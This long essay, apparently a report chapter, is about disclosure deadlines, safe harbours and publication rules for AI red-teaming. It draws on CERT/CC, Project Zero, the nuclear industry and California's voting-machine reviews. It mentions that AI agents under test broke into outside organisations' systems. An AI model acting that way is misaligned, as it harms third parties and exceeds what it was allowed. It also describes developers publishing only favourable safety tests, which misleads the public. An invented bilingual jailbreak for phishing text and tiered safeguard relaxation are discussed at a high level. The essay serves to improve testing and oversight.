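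By then a compromise had existed for ten years. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports of flaws since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told a security mailing list that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a fix existed. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold "exploits", programs that show how to attack a flaw.

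Under the usual procedure today, the finder sends the maker a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw and a date for publication. The maker acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and works on a fix, sometimes with the finder's help. When the date comes, the finder publishes. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that if the maker stops replying, some finders give notice and publish, while others ask CERT/CC to help them reach the maker.

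### CERT/CC and Project Zero in 2026

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives makers 45 days before a flaw is published. The period starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the maker, so a maker can't gain time by ignoring the email. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC thinks a shorter deadline wouldn't help, because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet. It also says that without a deadline, finders often publish in frustration to force the maker to act.

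Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, had a longer and more complicated rule until November 2026. Under this *90+30 policy*, the software's maker had 90 days to release a fix. If it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. A maker that needed more time could ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. Willis (2021), who works on the team, announced the extra 30 days. Willis (2025) added a public notice within about a week of each report, which named the product and the deadline but did not describe the flaw.

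On 13 November 2026 the team replaced the rule with a single date, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports. It now publishes 90 days after its report, fixed or not. This falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table shows the normal publication date under each rule, counted from the day of the report:

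| The maker releases a fix on | Project Zero's old rule | Project Zero now | Project Zero from January 2028 | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 45 |

For now, the new rule gives more time to a maker that fixes flaws quickly, because the details used to come out 30 days after the fix. The change will start to hurt in 2027.

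Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons, all of which concern AI. Language models help attackers find the same flaw while it is still secret. They also help attackers work backwards from a fix to the flaw, so the 30-day wait gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one.

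Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's software, announced a similar change three days later. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had instead left the timing open by default.

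Software makers warned Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws, and that they might neglect worse flaws reported by people who set no deadline. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted maintainers would "burn out and give up". Anthropic's own figures make his prediction plausible. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Some of those reports were presumably recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But a deadline can only speed up people with time to spare, which volunteers who maintain free software often lack.

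### Why a deadline gives the finder power

If publication needs the maker's agreement, the maker can keep a flaw secret by doing nothing. A deadline prevents this, because the finder will publish when it passes unless the maker persuades them to wait.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let makers choose when to disclose flaws, and many fixes took over six months while some flaws went unfixed (Google Project Zero, 2019). The researchers then set a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws under this deadline before the team published them, including fixes made during a 14-day grace period introduced in 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since that change, makers fixed 1,629, or 85%, within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period.

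The team compiled these figures itself, and makers may have become faster for other reasons. They may also answer Google more quickly than they would answer a stranger. Still, the difference is large, and the team mentions one maker that responded to the policy by releasing security updates twice as often.

A deadline works only if makers believe it will be enforced. Google extended Project Zero's deadlines in just 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that were unusually hard to repair.

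The team also has a rule that if a maker replies that the reported behaviour isn't a security problem and that it won't fix it, the team publishes the details straight away. The maker has little reason to object, since it has said there is nothing to protect. This rule would suit AI well, and an AI developer that answers "the model is working as intended" should expect the details to be published immediately.

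### How flaws in models differ

A fix to a model often makes a flaw rarer without removing it. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time, and the developer reduces that to 2% by retraining the model. Someone who tries the attack 50 times still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). The tester and the developer should therefore agree at the start on what will count as fixed, such as no successes in 300 attempts that include new wordings of the attack.

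The model may also change during the wait. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that users of an online service often can't tell which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the developer has dealt with it. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix it for everyone at once, so users don't need an extra month to install an update. If the model's weights have been published, however, old copies stay on other people's computers, where the developer can't repair them.

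Whether an output is a flaw can depend on the developer's policy. A chatbot's crude joke about a politician may break one developer's rules but be allowed under another's. A tester who reports such a joke to both developers should expect different answers, and both answers may be honest.

An attack that works on one model often works on others. In computer security, Project Zero reports shared flaws to whoever has to write the fix and generally refuses to tell anyone else, because it has seen wider sharing cause leaks and slow fixes. CERT/CC instead tells anyone it trusts who can help, often including makers whose products are unaffected. Anthropic likewise aims to notify everyone affected before publishing a flaw that affects many projects. CERT/CC's practice seems better for AI, since a developer may not know that its model has the weakness until someone tells it what to try. But each extra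 recipient could leak the flaw, which is a good reason to keep the deadline short.

One of Project Zero's main arguments doesn't apply to jailbreaks. The team says that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because each report usually covers one step of an attack and the rest takes skilled work. A jailbreak is often the whole attack, and anyone can paste it into a chat window. Testers can therefore use CERT/CC's old distinction between a flaw and an exploit. On the deadline, they can publish what the model does and how often, and withhold the exact wording if it would help someone cause serious harm.

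### Standard reports and somewhere to send them

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a process similar to coordinated disclosure in security, but for a wider range of model flaws. Developers would document more fully what a model is meant to do, so that testers could identify which claim the model had failed to meet. The scope would widen as new kinds of problems emerged, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The DEF CON 32 exercise tried much of this, although the developer sat on the panel.

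In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues made three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Testers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules. Developers would run programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could use tags to direct reports. Meta, for example, might subscribe to every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity.

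The closest thing anyone has built is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, and the form run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Most asked for little more than the model's name, although a flaw in Claude may depend on whether the tester reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to.

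FLARE-AI begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory, and produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the report or send it to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally.

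This removes much tedious work, but sending a report to four developers doesn't make any of them answer. FLARE-AI cannot set a deadline or settle a dispute. When the paper came out in June 2026, the system was an early demonstration, and Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes. Staff of CERT/CC, Google and Hugging Face helped write the paper, which should make it easier to get those organisations to use the system. FLARE-AI also makes the argument over whether AI needs its own disclosure centre somewhat less contentious, since the same report can go to a security coordinator and to an AI database.

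Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish bounty reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after it fixes the flaw. Other developers could easily copy this policy. But it doesn't cover flaws that Google leaves unfixed, and testers need a deadline most for those flaws.

### Laws and contracts that deter testers

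People who test a model without an invitation often have reason to worry that reporting a flaw could harm them. Everything so far assumes that testers can report flaws safely.

The most immediate problem is that developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which is what a red-teamer does. The developer can respond by suspending the account, without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that developers discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A suspension ends the test and may also cut the tester off from a tool she needs for her ordinary work.

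Computer-crime law is more frightening but probably less likely to matter. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and lawyers have long argued over when breaking a website's rules counts as that. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. This policy applies to federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also covers only security research, which may not include showing that a chatbot encourages self-harm or treats Muslims worse than Christians, even though these are serious flaws.

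Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. In October 2024 the Librarian refused one for research on bias and similar problems in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles to this research came from companies' control of their own platforms, through measures such as account bans, and that an exemption would not remove them.

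The Office thought that something other than section 1201 was holding researchers back, so its refusal was not a ruling that red-teaming breaks copyright law. But the refusal left researchers dependent on developers' goodwill, and no other branch of government stepped in.

Also in 2024, Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere) in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. None offered full protection for good-faith research into the harmful behaviour of models. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* repeated that no major developer did so, and added that their policies often discouraged outside testing. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect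 their accounts. With only the legal promise, a developer could still stop any test it disliked by suspending the researcher's account.

### Safe harbours on offer in 2026

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January (HackerOne, 2026). It is a promise that any organisation can adopt, and it aims to give people who test AI the kind of protection that HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor has offered security researchers since 2022. HackerOne argues that an explicit statement is necessary because the law is unclear. The older Gold Standard text excludes research done for extortion, and HackerOne advises researchers to ask first in borderline cases.

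It is unclear how many AI developers have adopted the new promise. The older one has spread slowly. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of 590 programmes on the platform (29%), nearly four years after the promise was launched. The raw data are private, so nobody else can check the count.

In its HackerOne terms, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, but it asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. This leaves the company in control of disclosure. Anthropic sets no time limit on the request, although it also refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. Anthropic will soon give other software makers 30 days to deal with a serious flaw, and it would be fair for outsiders to give Anthropic the same.

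Legislatures have done a little to support people who report flaws. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a 2016 French law protects people who report a vulnerability in good faith, but only if they report it exclusively to the national cybersecurity agency. It does not protect testers who also warn the public. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to the same map. In Britain, a clause to reform the Computer Misuse Act was under discussion in September 2026 (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

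### Abusers who pose as researchers

Developers have an understandable reason to hesitate before promising never to suspend researchers. If they make that promise, a criminal caught using their model to write malware will claim to be a researcher, and his prompts may look exactly like a red-teamer's.

Anthropic deals with this by checking people before it relaxes the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security work. Individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify for the first, but only organisations can get the second, which allows simulated attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten hacking challenges. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded in the first tier and 34 in the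 second, so an impostor admitted to the second tier would gain a great deal.

Vetting is therefore reasonable when a developer removes safeguards. It is much harder to justify for someone who attacks the public product with the safeguards on, because a promise not to sue that person doesn't make the model any more helpful to them. If the developer does the vetting, it also controls who may test its product.

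A safe harbour for the public product could instead depend on conduct. It would protect anyone who:

- uses only their own accounts and invented data;
- stops once they have enough attempts to show how often the attack works;
- reports the flaw within two weeks and doesn't sell it or demand money for silence;
- keeps any dangerous output private and deletes it when the developer has a copy.

An automatic system will still sometimes suspend an honest tester, because it has access only to her prompts, not her intention. The developer should then let her show her notes to a person within a few days. If the developer still refuses to reinstate her, she should be able to appeal to someone outside the company, such as a university that has agreed to review these cases. A criminal could fake notes, but he would also need to have reported his attack to the developer, who could then block it.

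### A flaw in four developers' models

Suppose a tester finds that four chatbots will write a message that imitates a bank and asks for the reader's password if the request is split between two languages. The chatbots' developers, all invented, are Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. The attack works in 30 of 50 attempts on Alder's model, 22 on Birch's, 41 on Cedar's and 17 on Dogwood's. She sets a 45-day disclosure deadline, the same as CERT/CC's.

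| Date in 2027 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 0 | The tester sends the same report to all four developers and to CERT/CC. It gives 18 February as the publication date. |
| 6 January | 2 | Alder, Birch and Cedar acknowledge the report. |
| 11 January | 7 | She announces that she has reported a flaw to four developers, and gives the deadline but no details. |
| 19 January | 15 | Dogwood still hasn't replied, so CERT/CC tries other contacts at the company. |
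| 26 January | 22 | Alder adds a filter. The original wording now fails 100 times out of 100, but new wordings work in 6 of 100 attempts. |
| 1 February | 28 | Birch replies that its policy allows such messages, because companies use them to train staff to recognise fraud. |
| 8 February | 35 | Cedar asks for four more weeks to retrain its model. |
| 11 February | 38 | She sends all four developers her draft and invites each to add a short statement. |
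| 18 February | 45 | She publishes a description of the flaw, the success rates and the statements, and notes that Dogwood did not reply. She leaves out the exact wording. |
| 18 March | 73 | She tests all four models again, publishes the new rates and decides whether to release the wording. |

Alder will want to call the flaw fixed. She reports both results, and readers can see that the filter mostly recognises the original wording.

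Birch has said that it won't change anything, so under Project Zero's rule the researcher could publish on 1 February. She is waiting because the details would also expose Cedar's users, and Cedar is working on a fix. She prints Birch's answer, which may be a good one, beside her own opinion that a stranger with a free account is unlikely to be training bank staff.

Cedar gets its four weeks before the wording is published, but the existence of the flaw is disclosed without that delay. Cedar's users can then be careful in the meantime, and Cedar has an incentive to finish the fix on time.

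Dogwood's silence is no reason to publish earlier or later. If she waited for an answer, developers would learn that they could delay publication by not replying. Publishing early to punish Dogwood would hurt the other three developers and their users. If Dogwood's model still fails in March, she has to weigh how much the wording would help a criminal. It would probably help little, since people have long written fraudulent emails without AI, so she can release it. If the chatbots had been explaining how to make a nerve agent, she would need to withhold the wording for as long as any of the four models still answered.

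If someone else posts the attack on 20 January, secrecy would no longer protect anyone, and she should tell the developers and publish her own account within days. Google and Anthropic both cut the deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

CERT/CC can also decline a case, and may well think a fraudulent email written by a chatbot falls outside its work. An organiser should find a coordinator that accepts such reports before the exercise starts, because a tester who begins looking for one on day 15 has already lost a third of the 45 days.

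## Publishing the results

A tester who finds one flaw can give the developer a deadline and then publish the flaw herself. A full report on an exercise is harder to publish, because it often includes material that the developer supplied in confidence and because an unfavourable one can do the developer much more damage. Developers can also reasonably argue that their staff will talk more openly to outsiders if nothing they say becomes public. The American nuclear industry has run its own safety reviews on this principle since about 1980.

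### Confidential grades for American reactors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO gives the report to the company and lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission read it, but does not publish it.

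Joseph Rees explains in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), why companies take a secret grade seriously. Their chief executives met once a year, and INPO's president showed them everyone's grades by name, so a chief executive with a bad plant looked bad in front of his peers. The plants' mutual insurer also requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

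Because INPO keeps its findings confidential, people who might otherwise consult a lawyer first speak to it frankly, but the public cannot see its warnings. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, and people living nearby could not have known that it was worried. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked only after that, when INPO's president wrote to the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left.

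In the 1980s an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to obtain reports on plant incidents by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public. An AI developer could make the same argument about anything it chose to share with a government.

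The evidence that INPO's approach works is encouraging but weak. In 1980 the average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. But every company joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its rules over the same period. Even if INPO deserves much of the credit, it might have done as well if it had published its grades.

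AI developers could easily copy INPO's confidentiality but would find the rest of its system much harder to copy. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, lists confidentiality agreements, but not a right to publish, among the elements of an effective outside assessment, and it wants assessors to get only the information they need. AI has no mutual insurer that charges more for a bad grade and no regulator like the NRC to back the reviewers. AI developers also compete for the same customers, whereas American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies in INPO's early years and so lost little by showing one another their weaknesses.

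### The IAEA's 90-day rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes publication the default for reports by its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs). The programme, set up in 1982, sends teams to nuclear plants at the invitation of the country concerned. Under the *OSART Guidelines* (2022), a team spends almost three weeks at the plant and includes nobody from the host country. The plant helps to set the scope of the review. The team and the plant agree on detailed technical notes, which stay restricted, and the team leader uses them to write the official report. The plant and the national regulator can comment on a draft. The IAEA lifts the restriction on the final report 90 days after sending it to the government, unless the government asks to keep it restricted.

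The OSART report therefore becomes public by default, whereas an INPO report would become public only if somebody broke a confidence. Many plants post their OSART reports online themselves, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*. Keeping the notes restricted also protects some of the candour that INPO values, because an engineer can explain a problem to a reviewer without the conversation being published.

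A government can keep an entire IAEA report on a nuclear plant secret just by asking. The public record also favors the plants, because the IAEA publishes their good practices immediately after a visit but waits 90 days to publish their problems, and leaves the problems out of its database of results if the report remains restricted. Because the review team and the plant have to agree on the notes, a reviewer may also accept milder wording.

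The team returns after 12 to 18 months to check what the plant has done. According to an IAEA analysis of 35 such visits between 2012 and 2018, plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95% of the findings. This is good evidence that plants act on the reviews, though the IAEA was assessing its own programme, and "satisfactory progress" can include problems that still exist. The figure is not evidence that publication made the difference, because these plants had accepted the review, agreed on the findings and knew when the team would be back.

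For AI, the IAEA's default is the better starting point, except that the developer should be able to object to particular passages but not to the whole report.

### California's voting machines

California showed in 2007 that an organiser can publish a damaging red-team report without giving attackers instructions. Debra Bowen, the secretary of state, had commissioned the University of California to review the state's electronic voting systems. The red teams defeated the security of systems from all three makers they tested: Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia.

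The state published the red teams' reports on 27 July and three days later held a public hearing at which the makers could reply. It released the reviews of the software's source code on 2 August. The next day, six months before a presidential primary, Bowen withdrew her approval of the systems and reapproved them with stricter conditions.

The public reports described what an attacker could do and the general kind of weakness. The researchers put the details needed to repeat the attacks into confidential reports for the state. Voters and county officials could therefore see how serious the problem was while the machines were still in use.

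The makers complained that the testers had access no real attacker would have, including the source code, and had ignored the precautions at polling stations. The objection was fair, and readers could weigh it because the reports described the testers' access. But Matt Bishop, who led the red teams, pointed out that they had too little time and had probably missed some flaws. Ohio's own review, published that December, also found serious weaknesses in systems from Hart, the renamed Diebold and a third maker.

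Bowen could publish over the makers' objections because they needed her approval to sell their machines in California. An organiser of AI red-teaming usually has no such power, so it needs a contract, signed before testing starts, that gives it the right to publish.

### Five honest tests and one published pass

A right to publish one report is not enough if the developer can commission several. Suppose a weak model passes any one safety test with probability 0.3. Its developer commissions five independent tests from five honest evaluators and keeps the right to decide which reports come out. The chance that the model fails all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The developer therefore has a pass to show with this probability:

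1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, or about 83%

It publishes the pass and says nothing about the other tests. The published report may be accurate in every detail.

A published pass is weaker evidence when the developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose a good model passes each test with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be good or weak. If the developer commissions one test and must publish the result, a pass raises the chance that the model is good to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the developer commissions five tests and can choose which to publish, a good model will almost always pass at least one, and a weak model will do so 83% of the time. A published pass then raises the chance that the model is good to only 1 / (1 + 0.83), or 55%.

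Publishing all five results would help the reader far more. A weak model passes at least four of five tests only about 3% of the time, compared with about 92% for a good one.

Drug companies have published trial results selectively. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published studies of 12 antidepressants with the US drug regulator's records of 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies or their researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they had been positive.

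In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that AI companies have tested several variants of a model to get a good score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They worry that something similar could happen with safety tests. A developer could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because it could easily believe that an evaluator who failed its model was incompetent.

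### Announcing the test before it starts

Medical researchers register trials before starting them, and red-teamers can do the same. The organiser posts an entry on a public site that dates each entry and does not let anyone delete it. The entry lists the developer, the organiser, the model, the question, the result that would count as a failure, the start date and the latest publication date. It leaves out the attacks because the developer should not see them in advance.

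If the publication date passes without a report, anyone can ask why. An organiser that abandons a test should add the reason to the entry.

If a developer does not want competitors to know that an unreleased model exists, the site could seal the entry until the model's release or for six months, whichever comes first. Until then, the site would show only that the developer has one sealed entry and when it will open, so readers would at least know how many tests to expect.

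Registration does not reveal tests that were never registered. Evaluators could refuse to run unregistered tests, and the AI Evaluator Forum is well placed to make this a condition of its standard. The organiser should also ask the developer for a signed list of every outside test of the same model on the same subject, and publish the response in the report. A developer willing to stay silent about a failed test may still hesitate to sign a false list.

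The contract should also cover advertising. If the developer quotes any result before publication, the organiser should be allowed to publish the full report that day.

### Redactions and the developer's reply

The organiser and the developer should agree on the grounds for redaction before anyone knows what the testers will find. The broadest ground in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter is intellectual property. An organiser can make it much narrower by asking the developer to list its trade secrets before testing begins, so that the developer can't respond to a bad result by claiming that the embarrassing part is a trade secret.

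The rest of the procedure takes five weeks:

1. The organiser sends the complete draft to the developer and to a referee, whom both sides chose before the test.
2. The developer has 15 working days to correct facts, request redactions and write a reply. It gives one of the agreed grounds for each redaction. If it sends nothing, the organiser publishes anyway.
3. The organiser accepts or refuses each request within three working days, and the referee settles any dispute in the next five.
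4. The organiser publishes within 25 working days of sending the draft. If the developer releases the model sooner, the organiser publishes a summary on the day of release.

OSART reports are held for 90 days before publication. That would be too long for AI, because a developer could launch a model and replace it in little more time than that. If red-teamers find an urgent danger, they should tell those who can fix it without waiting for the draft report.

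The published text should mark every redaction where it occurs. In a report on HealthChat, the invented medical chatbot, a marked passage might read:

> HealthChat recommended more than the safe maximum dose in 14 of 60 conversations after the tester [23 words removed because they describe a working attack. The developer requested the removal, and the organiser agrees. The next review is on 1 September 2027].

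A reader can see from this note that the attack worked in 23% of conversations and that the hidden words describe only the method. If the organiser disagreed with the redaction, it would say so in the note, as METR has the right to do at Anthropic. Without an explanation, the reader couldn't tell whether the redaction hid a dangerous recipe or a chief executive's email.

Redactions should not change the conclusion a reader would draw. Suppose a developer asks to remove the sentence "staff knew about this fault before launch" because it comes from a document on the developer's list of secrets. The referee could let the developer remove the document's name and technical contents, but should keep the sentence.

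The developer's reply belongs next to the finding it answers. The IAEA does this after its follow-up visits, printing the plant's response below each problem and the reviewers' comments below that. A developer may have a good answer, such as that the testers used a setting no clinic has switched on, and readers should not have to look for it in a press release. The organiser publishes the reply in full, even if it is unconvincing, but sets a word limit so that a long reply doesn't obscure the finding.

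### What should stay private

Some details would do real damage if they came out. The aim is to hold back those details and still tell the public as much as possible about the result:

| Detail | How long it stays private | Who decides | What the public gets instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon | Indefinitely | Outside specialists with the necessary clearance | The general kind of help the model gave, and a signed statement from the specialists |
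| A working attack | As long as it could help someone cause serious harm | The organiser, after testing the attack again | The type of attack and how often it works |
| Patients' or testers' personal data | Permanently | The organiser | An invented example that shows the same fault |
| Trade secrets on the agreed list | Two years, unless the referee extends it | The referee | Enough of a summary to follow the reasoning |
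| Test questions kept for later use | Until the organiser retires them | The organiser | A few examples, and an account of how specialists wrote the rest |

The developer should not decide alone whether to publish findings about weapons. If testers find that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, the finding is both hazardous to publish and embarrassing to the developer, so outsiders could not tell whether the developer withheld it for safety or to protect its reputation. The testers should not decide alone either, because a security engineer may not realise that an ordinary-looking temperature or ingredient is the information an attacker lacks.

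McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is a good solution if the statement is specific. Readers learn very little from "We have reviewed the confidential annex." The institute should list what it read and state whether the omitted evidence supports the published conclusion. A government institute may depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, so a university specialist should sign the statement too.

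ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government's AI safety institute, gives stricter advice. It argues for as much openness as possible, but says evaluators should withhold from the public any feature of a test that could help someone misuse a model. Read literally, this could cover most of a red-team report, since even knowing that long conversations work better than short ones would help an attacker somewhat. California's makers could have used the same rule to suppress nearly everything. Whoever decides what to publish should consider how much harm an attacker could do with a detail and how much the detail would help, and publish it if either is very small.

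### Releasing the data in stages

The Canadian post distinguishes three audiences. The public needs to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer needs the details of a weakness to fix it. An organiser can use these distinctions to set a timetable for releasing the results.

On publication day, everyone gets the report, the counts behind each figure and a set of harmless conversations. Researchers can apply to read the full logs under a confidentiality agreement that bars them from disclosing dangerous details but leaves them free to give their opinion of the test. The organiser should decide who qualifies, because a developer might turn down its critics. After six months, the organiser attacks the model again and adds the new results to the original report. It then releases the wording of attacks that are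 no longer dangerous.

Evaluators should withhold some test questions for longer. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question and its answer may be in a model's training data by the next test. The Canadian institute warns that a developer can also use released questions to generate similar ones for training, and concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large share of the questions to reduce the risk much.

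Withholding questions from the public does not help, however, if the developer has logged the testers' prompts. The organiser should save some untried attacks from its reserve set for the test six months later. If HealthChat resists the attacks in the first report but fails against similar ones from the reserve set, the developer has probably fixed only the reported examples and left the underlying fault in place.

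### What a reader needs in order to check a report

Evaluators may spend months inside a company and still publish nothing that an outsider can check. The think tank Brookings made this point in the title *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The statement "Six experts had deep access and found no major concerns" describes an opportunity to find something out. To provide evidence, the experts would have to tell readers which records they examined, how they chose them, what they would have counted as a major concern and what they saw.

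In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems. But he objects that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard called STREAM, a checklist for reports on whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers benchmarks, and they regard red-teaming as a different method with many of the same needs. Several of them work for METR and SecureBio, which evaluate models, so they know what evaluators can realistically report but also have an interest in what the standard requires.

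The international network of government AI institutes has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its first joint guidance, from NAAIMES (2026), explains how outside evaluators can choose, design and run a test. The Canadian post, part of a series that accompanies this guidance, adds conflicts of interest to what a report must disclose; STREAM's summary checklist does not mention them.

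Put together and adapted to red-teaming, the requirements look like this:

| Subject | What the report should contain | In the HealthChat report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm in question, and the result that would rule it in or out | More than one dangerous dose in 100 ordinary questions counts as a failure |
| System | Exact version, settings and safeguards | HealthChat 3.2, with results for filters on and off in separate columns |
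| Testing | The testers' skills and hours, the number of attempts and how they looked for weaknesses | 12 testers, 720 hours, and a count of different ideas as well as prompts |
| Example | At least one attempt with the model's full answer | A conversation about an invented patient's painkillers |
| Grading | How the organiser wrote the rules, who applied them and how often they agreed | Two pharmacists graded each dose, and a third settled disagreements |
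| Results | Average and worst results, number of runs and uncertainty | Separate figures for each harm and each language |
| Comparison | How people do on the same task, or why that comparison makes no sense | Doses that nurses gave for the same questions |
| Conclusion | How the evidence supports it, what would have disproved it and who disagreed | One doctor thought the failure mark was too lenient, and explains why |
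| Interests and terms | Who paid, who has ties to the developer, what access the team had and who could redact | The contract, the declarations and a log of refused requests |

STREAM also calls for reporting how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. If the evaluators delivered their findings the day before release, those findings probably had little influence on the decision to release the model.

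Comparing a model with people can change how readers interpret a result. It sounds alarming if HealthChat gets 4% of doses wrong, but less so if nurses with the same information get 8% wrong rather than 1%. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have described models as better than the average human without saying how expert those humans were.

Reporting uncertainty matters for the same reason. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 doesn't show that another model is better. The interval estimates how the model would do on similar questions. It is suitable for HealthChat's preset questions about doses, but not for the testers' attacks, which were chosen because the testers expected them to succeed.

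A report can include everything in the table and still describe a bad test. STREAM grades how well a developer reports an evaluation, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it does not measure the quality of the evaluation itself. If the HealthChat team had asked only about headache tablets, a complete report would still get full marks. But the report would also include the questions, so a pharmacist could point out that none of them were about insulin.

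## Investigating accidents and protecting those who report them

Several safety tests of AI models caused harm outside the laboratory in 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models that Anthropic was testing broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. Someone has to investigate such accidents, and staff who notice a danger before an accident need a safe way to report it. In aviation, separate institutions handle investigations and reports.

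### Accident investigation under Annex 13

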